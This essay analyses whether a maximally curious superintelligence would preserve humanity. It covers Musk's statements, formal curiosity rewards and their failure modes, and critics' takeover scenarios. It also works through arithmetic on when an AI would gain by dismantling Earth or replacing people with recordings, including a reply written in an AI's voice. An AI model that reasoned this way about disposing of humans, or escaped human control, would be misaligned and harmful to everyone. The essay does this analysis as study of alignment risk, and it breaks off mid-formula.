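# Whether a maximally curious superintelligence would preserve or neglect humanity

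## What is the claim that a curious AI would keep humans?

Elon Musk has made versions of the argument that a curious artificial intelligence (AI) would keep humans around since April 2023, and in July of that year he made it the safety case for his new AI company, xAI. Musk holds that humans are interesting, that an AI whose deepest aim is to understand the universe would notice this, and that it would therefore prefer a universe with humans in it. If he is right, a developer could make a very powerful AI fairly safe by making it curious, without first working out what is good for people and programming that in, a method Musk distrusts.

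### The basic ideas

The argument is about superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than any human at nearly every mental task, including planning and invention. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. At Davos in January 2026, Musk forecast an AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2027, and one smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

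What such a system would do depends on what it wants. Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants because they help with another goal. For someone who loves stamps, collecting them is a final goal. Working an evening job to pay for them is an instrumental goal, and the collector would quit after inheriting enough money. Similarly, an AI that keeps humans only as a means to something else would lose its reason to keep them once it found a better means.

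A maximiser is an agent that picks whatever yields the most of what it values. A stamp collector who was a maximiser would keep going after filling an album, buying every stamp in existence and then cutting down forests to print more.

A curiosity drive is a final goal of learning new things, rather than learning them because they are useful. An oil company learns about rock by drilling test wells, but it stops once it has found oil. An amateur astronomer who spends nights at a telescope for no practical gain has something like a curiosity drive. Musk usually mentions curiosity together with truth-seeking, which means aiming for accurate beliefs. The two are different, since a bookkeeper who checks every figure twice is seeking the truth about the accounts but may have no curiosity drive.

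Taken literally, a "maximally curious" superintelligence is a maximiser that always does whatever it expects to learn the most from. It would keep humans only if it expected to learn more from them than from anything else it could do with the same matter and energy. Musk may have something weaker in mind, an AI that is very curious but also cares about other things. Such an AI might keep humans even if they were only slightly interesting to it.

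### How Musk's wording changed

Musk was publicly pessimistic about AI before he became more hopeful. In an earlier interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he warned that machines could do to humans what humans did to other primates, which now live in small pockets of habitat. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. A few months later he founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

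In April 2023, before launching xAI, Musk proposed an AI called "TruthGPT" in a Fox News interview with Tucker Carlson. He said that an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans, because they are an interesting part of it. He explained the idea more fully when he presented xAI in July, in a live audio talk on Twitter Spaces. The safest AI, he said, would be one that is "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*), because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He argued that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together are probably less interesting than humanity, and that Mars is "much less interesting than Earth with humans on it", according to the transcript published by Readwise. *Elon Musk’s AI startup is about to release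 its tech* (Taylor, 2023) quotes a shorter version from the same month, in which Musk said that a maximally curious AI is "going to be pro-humanity". In 2023 Musk also called for government oversight, in the form of a referee for the industry, and for cooperation between companies as further safeguards.

The safety argument seems to have been more Musk's than the company's. Eleven members of the founding team introduced themselves at the launch, and none said that curiosity would protect humanity. Christian Szegedy wanted an AI as good at mathematics as any human. Kyle Kosic thought the biggest danger was a monopoly by a couple of firms and saw xAI as a source of competition. Others talked about useful products for everybody. They did share Musk's aim of understanding the universe.

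By late 2025 Musk had expanded his formula to three qualities an AI should have: truth, beauty and curiosity. He repeated them in January 2026. Beauty does not clearly strengthen the case for keeping people, since an AI that valued it might prefer other beautiful things, such as crystals. At Davos that month Musk described his outlook on life as a "philosophy of curiosity". He wants to know how the universe began, whether physicists have the right account of it, and which questions nobody has thought to ask. Someone with that outlook could easily want an AI to share it.

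Musk gave the fullest version of the argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He started from xAI's mission, to understand the universe, and tried to derive the rest of the argument from it. He reasoned that nothing can understand the universe unless it exists and is curious, so an AI devoted to the mission would want there to be more intelligence, of more kinds, and would want it to last. He added, as a corollary, that the AI would also be curious about where humanity is heading and so would have a reason to carry humanity into the future.

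The 2023 argument was directly about preserving humanity. An AI with this mission would protect intelligence first, and humanity's preservation would follow from that. Musk expects humans to account for less than 1 per cent of intelligence before long.

Patel replied that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans look like three separate aims. On the third, Musk repeated his earlier comparison with Mars, saying that it is a bunch of rocks and that it would be more interesting to "see humanity grow and prosper" than to eliminate it. When Patel asked why the AI would not find robots even more interesting, Musk gave a new reason. He said that wiping out humanity would free up only enough material for a minuscule increase in the number of robots, all of them much alike, while the AI would lose the information that humanity carries and any chance of seeing how humanity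 turns out.

Musk added that he would tell Grok directly not to forget to expand human consciousness. If care for humans followed from the mission, this instruction would be redundant, though a cautious engineer might still add it as a safeguard. An AI that needs the instruction gets its concern for people from something other than curiosity.

In July 2026, Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that his "philosophical conclusion" had moved from fear to optimism, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). The interview was recorded a day before OpenAI, a rival developer, disclosed that some of its models had broken into another company's systems during a security test. According to a transcript from Cockatoo, Musk again said the most important thing for safety is that an AI be maximally truth-seeking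 and curious. If it is, Musk said, "I think it will foster humanity," which is a much stronger claim than that it would find people more interesting than an asteroid.

Musk made the same case to the biographer Walter Isaacson, in an interview recorded on 6 August and broadcast on 20 October. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), he said that an AI curious about life and the universe may prefer that humanity keep developing and settle several planets. In a longer Chinese translation of the interview, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk argues that a civilisation spread over many planets gives a curious mind far more to study than a dead universe.

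On 1 December 2026, Musk gave a different reason for keeping humans on a podcast by Tablet magazine, of which 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) is an edited Chinese translation. The interviewer raised Musk's old remark that humans may be no more than a boot loader, the small program that starts up a computer, for digital intelligence. Musk answered that humans should not step aside for that reason. He said nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, whereas humans have shown that they can cope with conditions on Earth, so they ought to remain as a backstop. He also wanted people to teach AI to value freedom of action, thought and speech. Neither idea depends on humans being interesting. The first is an instrumental reason, which would weaken as the machines proved reliable. The second is a moral value that somebody has to put into the AI on purpose.

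xAI itself changed hands during this period. Musk merged it first with X, the social network that used to be Twitter, and then with SpaceX. Condon and O'Brien (2026), in *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*, reported the second merger in February 2026, and Fortune put the value of the deal at $1.25 trillion. What began as a separate company is now SpaceX's AI division.

### The limits Musk sets

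Musk does not present any of this as guaranteed, telling Patel that "these things are only probabilities, they're not certainties." He acknowledged that an AI might not adhere to the mission its makers gave it, but argued that trying is better than not trying. In November 2023 he said that the probability of AI going bad was not zero. 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落* (2026), a Chinese report on the Tablet podcast, says he also puts the chance that a superintelligence kills all or nearly all humans above zero.

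Musk is blunter about control, telling Patel that it would be foolish to assume humans could stay in charge of AI if there is a million times more artificial intelligence than biological intelligence. He told The Economist that it would be "an exercise in vanity" to imagine himself controlling something so much smarter than he is, and that humans will probably not be in control in ten years. In August he told the staff of Cursor, a coding software company that SpaceX had just bought, that AI will inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX must therefore build it before others do. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, found this nonsensical, asking why it should matter who builds AI first if nobody can control it. The curiosity argument offers a partial answer. If humans will lose control whatever anyone does, the AI's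 goals at that point matter enormously, and its builders are the people who can influence them, though it is uncertain whether the goals they choose would last.

"Keeping humans" can mean several things, and Musk moves between them in his statements. It can mean that some humans survive, that they live well, with health, company, and something worth doing, or that they govern themselves and can change course when they dislike where things are going. Humans could have one of these without the others. A prisoner survives but may not live well, and a child in a loving home lives well but does not run the household. In 2023, Shin illustrated that survival alone is not enough with the 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer destroys humanity except for five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

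Musk's 2023 comparison with lifeless planets supported, at most, the claim that a curious AI would let humans survive. By 2026 he was forecasting that humanity would prosper, and the future he preferred was the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels where friendly superintelligences look after people who live very well. He has given up on human self-government in any sense that includes authority over the AI. Evidence that a curious AI would let humans live is not by itself evidence that they would prosper.

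### The argument in four premises

Musk has not laid his reasoning out as a proof. Put into numbered steps, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers can give an AI a curiosity drive that still governs it once it is superintelligent.
2. A superintelligence with that drive finds humans interesting.
3. It keeps what it finds interesting.
4. Life in its keeping is good for humans.

Therefore, if developers build a superintelligence with a curiosity drive, humans will survive and live well.

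Musk hedges most openly on the first premise, which is about engineering. He has put nearly all his effort into the second, but his comparison with Mars shows only that humans are more interesting than rocks. The third is less obvious than it sounds, because people do not always preserve the things that interest them. A reader may give away a novel after finishing it, and a chemist may burn a sample to find out what it is made of. Musk's remark about how few robots could be made from humanity's matter is best read as a defence of this premise, since it implies that an AI would gain little by using humans as material. He has offered hardly any argument for the fourth premise, and an interesting life is not always a pleasant one, as many biographies show.

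The first three premises together imply that humans would survive. The fourth is needed to conclude that they would also live well, and none of the four concerns self-government. Because the full conclusion needs all four, modest doubts about each premise make it much less certain. Suppose someone gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming that the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. An AI might still spare humans for some other reason, perhaps out of a moral value its makers gave it or because harming them was not worth the trouble, so this does not mean that the chance of disaster is 59 per cent.

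Musk's critics tend to dispute different premises. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, reject the first because they think nobody knows how to give an AI a goal its developer chooses. They also deny that happy, free people are the most interesting thing a superintelligence could make from the same matter. The essayist Scott Alexander replied to Musk in 2023 that an AI's interest in humans does not guarantee that it will treat them well. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the February interview point by point and discussed the state of safety work at xAI, "or the lack thereof". Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since the early 1990s, accepts that a curious AI would find humans interesting, but he expects the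 interest to fade and most such AIs to then leave for space. After hearing the comparison with Mars, Patel questioned the second premise by asking Musk, "Are humans really the most interesting collection of atoms?" Musk answered that they are more interesting than rocks.

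## What does "interesting" mean to a machine built to be curious?

When Musk says that people are more interesting than rocks, he uses "interesting" in its everyday sense, which a programmer can't use. To make a machine curious, somebody has to choose a quantity that the machine can calculate from its own experience, then train it to make that quantity as large as possible. Researchers have tried several such quantities since 1990, mostly in small programs that explore mazes and video games. Humans would fare well or badly depending on the quantity chosen, and one goal that is easy to mistake for curiosity would even give a machine a reason to get rid of them.

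The usual training method is reinforcement learning. A program, or agent, tries actions, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The reward normally comes from outside, like the score in a game. A curious agent has an intrinsic reward, which it calculates from how well its predictions or beliefs match what it observes. Whether training could turn such a reward into the main goal of a superintelligence is a separate question.

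### Three measures

Prediction error is the gap between what an agent expected to observe and what it observed. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the reward, in slightly simplified notation, as

reward = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

Here p is the probability that the agent's model gave to what then happened. Base-2 logarithms give the reward in bits. The agent earns 1 bit for an event it gave an even chance, and 10 bits for an event it gave a 1 in 1,024 chance. An agent with this reward goes wherever its forecasts are worst. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) writes that his first curious programs, in 1990, worked this way, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor with large errors would go on to reduce them.

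Information gain is how much an observation changes an agent's beliefs about how the world works. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities after every observation:

information gain = Σ p(h | x) × log [ p(h | x) / p(h) ]

In this formula, h is a hypothesis, x is the observation, p(h) is the hypothesis's probability before the observation, and p(h | x) is its probability afterwards. The sum runs over all the hypotheses. If an agent has eight equally likely hypotheses and an observation rules out four of them, it gains 1 bit. If the probabilities don't change, it gains nothing, however startling the observation was.

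Aslanides (2017), in *AIXIjs*, works out how much information an agent should expect to gain from an action. This expected gain is the average distance between what each hypothesis predicts and what the agent predicts overall, weighted by each hypothesis's probability. An agent that maximises information gain therefore looks for situations where its hypotheses make different predictions, much as a scientist does when choosing an experiment. It expects to learn nothing where they all make the same prediction, even if that prediction is that anything could happen.

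Compression progress is how much shorter an agent's description of its past observations becomes as it learns. Schmidhuber's formula comes down to a subtraction:

compression progress = L(old model, history) − L(new model, history)

L is the number of bits the agent needs to store everything it has observed so far, with the model's help. Both models must compress the same history. Otherwise, a run of easy observations would look like learning. Suppose a machine has recorded 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The record takes 1,000 bits at one bit per toss. Once the machine notices the bias, it can use short codes for long runs of heads and fit the record into about 470 bits, plus a few to state the bias. Its reward is the saving of a little over 500 bits, which it receives only once. Schmidhuber gives the example of Newton's law of gravity, a very short formula that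 shortens the description of every falling apple.

Schmidhuber distinguishes interest from beauty. By his definition, a thing is beautiful to an observer who can already describe it briefly, and interesting while the observer is still learning to describe it more briefly. Musk later called for an AI that values both, but on these definitions a thing can have one quality without the other. A perfect crystal, for example, would soon stop being interesting but would always be beautiful.

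All of these quantities depend on the observer. The digits of pi look random to an observer who only counts how often each digit appears, but a short program can generate them all. A superintelligence might likewise see patterns in human affairs that no human has noticed. It might also discover that most of what looks rich to us follows from a few rules, and learn those rules quickly.

The table applies the measures to four things. The entries follow from the definitions, since nobody seems to have run the comparison.

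| | Prediction error | Information gain | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rock | Almost none | Some at first, from its chemistry and age, then almost none | A little, then none |
| Random noise | As high as possible, for ever | None, once the agent knows that it is noise | None |
| A human city | High, and never zero | High at first, then lower as the agent learns how people behave | High at first, then lower unless the city produces new patterns |
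| A newly built society of AIs | Low or high, depending on the design | High at first, unless the agent can work out the society's behaviour from its code | High at first, and high again whenever the builder changes the design |

A city ranks above a rock in every column, so Musk's comparison holds up when stated precisely. But random noise ranks above the city on prediction error. And no column gives people a clear advantage over a society of AIs, which is closer to the comparison Patel was pressing Musk on.

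### The noisy television

Researchers ran into a problem with noise almost at once. An agent whose reward is prediction error will never leave a television that shows static, because it cannot predict the next picture and so the reward never stops. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

In the best-known demonstration, Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. The agents never saw the score, yet one version scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and another agent found its way through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. The agents even learned to stay alive, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict, so it earned them little reward. The team concluded that game designers are good at showing new things to players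 who make progress.

Noise did not trap the agents in any of these games, so the researchers tested for the problem in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. Without curiosity, agents never found the goal in any trial. With prediction error as an extra reward, they typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents did learn to reach the goal reliably after a much longer run.

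By then both the problem and its first remedy were nearly thirty years old. In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for reducing its prediction errors rather than for making them. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes a later remedy, in which one group had agents predict only the features of the world that their own actions could affect, so that they would ignore static in the background. This fails with the remote control in the maze, because the agent's own action changes the picture. The paper's own method estimates how much of each error is due to chance and subtracts it.

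Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still describe the problem as open. Their agent goes back to Schmidhuber's remedy. Its reward is the difference between the error it would have expected from the previous version of its model and the error of the current version. They prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that this reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero. In one test, a simulated car explored a hilly track, and an extra action replaced the car's view with random numbers. The noise reduced a standard prediction-error agent's coverage of positions and speeds from 91 to 13 per cent, and the new agent's from 76.5 to 67 per cent.

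Noise cannot supply information gain, so a machine rewarded only for information gain would have no reason to seek noise. However, *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey of the field, explains that nobody can yet estimate information gain efficiently in difficult tasks, so engineers use stand-ins. A stand-in can match information gain throughout training and diverge from it later.

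A superintelligence that wanted prediction error would keep watching television static even if it fully understood what it was watching. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent with a perfect model of a random process still earns the full reward, because even a perfect model of a fair coin is wrong half the time. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Scott Alexander (2023) extends this argument to an AI that valued complexity in the information-theoretic sense. Such an AI might behave well in training, where people are more complex than moon rocks, and later replace people with random noise, which is more complex still. He calls the scenario exaggerated, but suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have some loophole of this type, where something humans would find very boring scores higher than anything else.

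### How fast interest fades

Information gain and compression progress avoid the noisy-television problem, but both rewards eventually shrink as a machine learns a subject. That should worry anyone who hopes to stay interesting to it. A coin gives a simple arithmetic example.

Suppose an agent knows nothing about a coin's bias and treats every chance of heads between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely. On average, a flip teaches it an amount about the bias equal to its uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty it would still have if it knew the bias. Before the first flip, heads and tails look equally likely, so the agent's uncertainty is 1 bit. If it knew the bias, its uncertainty would range from 1 bit for a fair coin to none for a two-headed one, with an average of 0.72 bits over all possible biases. The first flip therefore teaches the agent roughly 0.28 bits about the bias,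 and the remaining 0.72 bits of uncertainty come from the randomness of the flip itself.

If the first flip comes up heads, the agent raises its estimate of the chance of heads to two in three. It then learns about 0.20 bits on average from the second flip, 0.06 from the tenth and 0.007 from the hundredth. For large n, it learns roughly 1/(2n) nats from the nth flip (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so it gains about half a bit each time the number of flips doubles. It learns 2.7 bits from the first hundred flips and only 9.4 from the first million. A reward for prediction error would stay at about 1 bit per flip over the same million flips of a fair coin.

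Hou and colleagues saw the same decline in their agents. They showed one agent two kinds of event: a handwritten digit that stayed the same and one that changed into another digit at random. The agent's reward from both fell to zero after about 150 steps. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the reward faded as the agent ran out of new areas it could reach. After about 20 million steps, the agent reached a part of the game it had never seen, and the reward rose sharply again.

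So an agent of this type can stay interested in something as long as it keeps producing novelty the agent can learn from. If somebody swapped the coin for a new one after every hundred flips, the agent could learn another 2.7 bits from each new coin, and the supply would never run out. Whether human history would keep such an agent interested depends on whether it is more like one coin or an endless supply of new ones.

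There is a good case that humanity would provide an endless supply of things to learn. People invent languages, religions, markets and machines, and each brings patterns that did not exist before. An observer who had learned everything about medieval villages would still have a lot to learn about stock exchanges. People also react to forecasts about themselves, so publishing a prediction can make it false. Musk seems to have something like this in mind when he says that an AI would want to see how humanity turns out.

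The case against humans remaining interesting starts from a distinction between learning facts and learning laws. An agent that studies one coin after another learns something about each coin, but eventually it learns nothing more about how coins work. A superintelligence that understood human brains and societies well enough might likewise see a new religion as one more example of a process it already knew. If its curiosity is about laws, the reward it can get from studying humans may be limited. An agent that starts with 1,000 equally likely theories of human behaviour can gain about 10 bits of information by finding the right one, and after that the rest of history can't tell it anything more about which theory is right. Doubling the number of theories raises that limit by only 1 bit.

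If the machine is curious about facts, people could supply them for ever, but so could almost anything that moves unpredictably. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave agents various intrinsic rewards in small simulated worlds, including an arena where monsters close in on the agent. An agent rewarded for learning the arena's current state turned until it saw a monster nearby, then kept its camera on the monster because its random movements always gave the agent something to find out. By that standard, a bottle of gas would also be endlessly interesting, which is another form of the noisy-television problem.

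How much human experience would interest a curious machine depends on how much of it the machine can learn to predict or compress, not on its volume alone. Schmidhuber estimates that a brain could store about 100,000 bits of sensory input per second over a lifetime of up to 3 billion seconds. Eight billion such lives would come to about 2.4 × 10²⁴ bits, but static could fill the same storage. No one seems to have measured how much of the human record an agent could learn to predict or compress.

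Human history clearly gives a curious machine more to learn than coin flips do, but I'm not sure people would produce new material fast enough to keep a superintelligence interested. People take decades to produce a new kind of institution, and an AI that thinks much faster than we do might understand it in an afternoon. In Schmidhuber's account, an agent also turns away from a subject it can still learn from when it could make progress more easily on another. He expects most curious AIs to turn from humans to the rest of space for similar reasons.

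### Learning more, or having less to learn

A curious agent wants to gain information, which is different from wanting to have no uncertainty left. Cramming for an exam serves both goals, but in other cases they can require opposite actions.

If a town's day tomorrow could go in any of eight equally likely ways, there are 3 bits of uncertainty about it. An agent that wants to learn can watch the town, gain 3 bits of information, and end the day with no uncertainty about what happened. An agent that wants certainty can also eliminate its uncertainty about tomorrow by bulldozing the town tonight. If the town is left standing, the day after brings another 3 bits of uncertainty, which the first agent welcomes as something to learn and the second counts as a loss. An empty lot brings none, so the second agent has a reason to prefer it. Musk's phrase "understand the universe" could describe either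 agent.

Alexander imagines a company that rewards an AI for every action that looks curious. The AI uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune, but it has actually learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it may empty the solar system so that it can be sure it knows every fact about it. In another of his examples, an AI is curious about things that exist but not about things that do not exist yet. It might forbid people to have children because children would make the world more complicated.

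Mowshowitz used the same point against Musk's remark that a curious AI would want to know where humanity will go. He wrote that this question is "easiest answered if the answer is 'nowhere'". He added that people would not like most of the ways to make the universe more understandable.

These are thought experiments, but Rhinehart and colleagues saw a small version of the behaviour in three simulated worlds. One had coloured dots that moved about a room until the agent froze them by tagging them, another had a bouncing box, and the third was the arena with the monsters. Agents rewarded for keeping their picture of the world both certain and unchanging hunted down and froze the dots and shot the monsters, although neither action earned them points. Agents rewarded for information gain mostly found the moving things and watched them. An agent given a mixture of the two rewards tended to pin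 the box against a wall without freezing it, so that it went on bouncing in a narrow gap. The researchers suspect that the remaining movement kept supplying information.

The researchers warn that in a world with living things, an agent of the stabilising kind "may learn to trap or destroy them", unless it expects cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more. Agents trained only to make their next observation predictable often avoided surprises by hiding in an empty room, leaving the dots alone. The researchers also note that an agent seeking information gain may set off chaotic events, because it learns more from them than from standing still. The experiments involved dots, boxes and cartoon monsters, and the watching agents had few ways to learn more by interfering.

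*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) mathematically compares agents that want to predict correctly with agents that want knowledge, assuming idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Each agent has a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its observations before it receives them. An agent that wants to make correct predictions will use the box to feed itself something predictable, and so will stop observing the world. An agent that wants knowledge will not rely on the box. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explained that such an agent cannot fake new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would plant. He admitted that this early knowledge-seeker was flawed, because in a world with chance events it might watch an untuned television for ever.

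Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, fixed this flaw by making information gain the agent's goal. They prove that their agent does not mistake noise for information, avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, add that the older, noise-prone design also learns to act optimally in the long run if the world contains no chance, so the fix matters in worlds that do. The theory shows that a goal of learning can be coherent without drawing the agent to noise or rewarding it for destroying things to make the world easier to predict. An agent that flattens a town learns what flattening does, but it gets no credit for questions about the town that it has made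 impossible to answer.

This is some comfort, but less than it may seem, because no real computer could run this agent, which has to weigh every computable world that might be the true one. The agent also avoids only the traps that would cut off its learning. Human extinction would remove one subject of study and leave the rest of the universe to explore, so a knowledge-seeker would weigh what it could still learn from people against what it could learn by using their matter and energy for something else.

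## Would humans be more interesting than whatever could replace them?

Musk compares Earth with Mars, but a superintelligence that took Earth apart would do so to make something it expected to learn more from, not a second Mars. A better argument for his conclusion is that humanity may be impossible to replace, so an AI that is unsure how much it could learn from people should not risk destroying them.

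### What only humanity could teach

As far as anyone knows, humans are the only species that has invented writing, science and machines, and their history has happened only once. An AI that destroyed them could create other societies, but it would have designed those itself, and something designed is often weaker evidence about the universe than something found. A biologist who wants to know how life might work elsewhere would rather have one real microbe from Mars than a thousand imaginary ones, because the imaginary ones may all share the same mistaken assumption.

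Real evidence would matter most to an AI that expected to meet aliens. In an open letter to future AIs, Chakrabarti (2025) points out that humanity is a real example of an advanced species that evolved, so it could be useful data for an AI that later meets another.

Humanity proves that evolution can produce a technological species, but nobody can estimate from one example how much such species differ. To find out, an AI might let many species evolve under different conditions, in simulations or on real planets, and use human history to check that its results are realistic. For this check, it would need an accurate record of the past more than it would need humans to survive. Future human history would also be less natural, because people living alongside a superintelligence would no longer be developing on their own. But they could still show how an evolved species copes with a superintelligence,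 which the AI might want to know before visiting other inhabited planets.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a bleaker story about aliens in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI keeps records of the humans who once lived, and its probes meet a distant civilisation. The aliens buy a copy of these records and run digital people from it, so neither they nor the AI needs the living originals. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living after superintelligence, and they do not consider it a happy one.

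Even an AI that wanted living people might not want all of them. *Elon Musk Says Common People Are Just NPCs With Limited Dialogue Trees* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Musk told Tablet in December 2026 that a lot of people seem like "NPCs", the scripted background characters in video games. Musk granted that they are definitely human but said they stay in their lane. A superintelligence that took the same view of nearly everyone could keep the few most surprising individuals and lose little. Chakrabarti's letter contains a reply, which is that a few people among many billions may produce insights far outside the ordinary, but the others sustain the civilisation those few depend on and supply the genes. An AI that could not predict who would produce the next surprise would have to keep a large population.

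### A letter to a superintelligence

Chakrabarti was updating an earlier letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, 2023). The economist James Miller and three co-authors posted it on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, on 18 March 2023, about a month before Musk proposed TruthGPT. They addressed it to a machine that is indifferent to people but could use their atoms for something else, and they expected the machine to find the letter before it could destroy anyone.

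Most of the letter's reasons for sparing humanity do not depend on curiosity. The AI might be inside a simulation that tests its behaviour, or its makers might have hidden a trap in its programming. Aliens or other AIs might refuse to trade with a machine that had killed its creators. But the letter opens with an argument from the AI's own ignorance, which a curious machine should take seriously. An AI that plans to turn planets into computers should expect to know far more later than it knows now, and it may then discover a use for humanity. It could perhaps bring people back, but that might take more resources than keeping them alive. If the AI is determined to kill everyone, the letter asks it at least to make sure first that it can revive them.

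Following that last request would remove the argument's best reason for restraint, because an AI that can recreate humanity loses nothing permanently by destroying it.

A critic replied on the same forum that the letter gave no figures to show that recreating people would take more resources than keeping them. The critic accepted that an AI has some reason to preserve humans as a hedge, but denied that it has any reason to preserve billions. People who conserve sloths, the critic argued, see no need for a billion of them. A few thousand humans would be enough, and the AI could house them in a space station and sterilise the Earth. If it only wanted to study dreams and hallucinations, it could keep a collection of living brains.

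The critic is right that the argument gives the AI a reason to preserve only what it could not get back. How many people it would need to keep depends on what it finds interesting. A few thousand people could carry much of humanity's genetic variety, but they could not keep thousands of languages alive or run a stock exchange. An AI curious about human biology could therefore make do with a few thousand, while one curious about human societies would need something closer to the present population. Curiosity alone would not give either AI a reason to let people choose how they lived.

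In a later paper, *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, Miller cautiously put humanity's chance of survival at between 10 and 40 per cent. He thinks the best hope is that even an AI without human values might find it useful to keep people alive and give them a small share of the universe's resources.

### The value of waiting

Economists have a precise version of the letter's argument. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced what economists now call quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. In the usual example, a landowner who waits a year to clear a forest can first find out whether it contains anything valuable, whereas one who clears it today cannot have it back next year.

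To apply this to humanity, suppose that an AI would gain 10 units of knowledge by dismantling Earth and using the material for something else. It does not yet know what people are worth to it. There is a 0.2 chance that humanity will prove worth 40 units, and a 0.8 chance that it will prove worth only 2. These numbers are invented, but they show how the reasoning works. The AI has three options:

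- Dismantle Earth now: 10
- Commit to keeping humanity for ever: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 2 = 9.6
- Wait, find out, then choose: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16

An AI that had to make a permanent choice today would dismantle Earth, because that is worth 0.4 units more than preserving humanity. If it can wait, it does much better, because it can keep humanity if humanity turns out to be worth 40 units and otherwise still get 10 units from dismantling Earth. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment. Here that is 16 − 10 = 6 units, so the AI should wait as long as the delay loses it less than 6 units.

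This reasoning does not require the AI to like people, or even to expect them to be interesting, since in the example they will probably turn out dull. But the benefit of waiting shrinks as the chance that they turn out to be interesting falls. If the chance of humanity being worth 40 were 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 5, waiting would be worth only 0.01 × (40 − 10), or 0.3 units, and even a small loss from the delay might exceed that.

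Waiting also protects people only while the AI is unsure. In four cases out of five, the AI in the example learns that humanity is worth 2 and dismantles Earth. A superintelligence might need only a short time to decide. One reader of Miller's letter, replying in the role of an AI, agreed to keep humans around until it knew they were no help, but warned them not to expect its uncertainty to save them for long.

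For Arrow and Fisher, an irreversible action can still be justified. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs in the usual way. The few attempts to measure this effect suggest that it may be modest. In a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, described in the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. Humanity's fate would likewise depend mostly on what the AI expected to learn from people and from the alternatives.

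So far the example assumes that the AI can discover humanity's worth by leaving it alone. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. In dependent learning, only the irreversible action produces the information. An oil company, for instance, may have to drill exploratory wells off California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. Dependent learning strengthens the case for at least some development.

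A curious AI may not know how much it could learn from a society of its own design until it has built one, just as an oil company may not know how much oil a field holds until it drills. But the company can start with a small test well. If the AI could likewise learn most of what it wanted to know from a small trial, it could run the trial on an asteroid and leave Earth alone until it had the results.

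### What a recording changes

The forest example may also differ from humanity's case because the landowner cannot keep a copy of the forest, while a superintelligence might be able to keep a copy of us. The copy could be a record of every person and document, or a simulation that continues our history. The arithmetic shows how good a copy would have to be, and whether that is achievable is a question for later.

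Let W be what humanity would be worth to the AI if it stayed alive, and let s be the share of that worth that a recording captures. Suppose that making the recording costs nothing. By keeping living people, the AI gets W. By recording them and then dismantling Earth, it gets 10 + sW. Living people win only if

(1 − s) × W > 10

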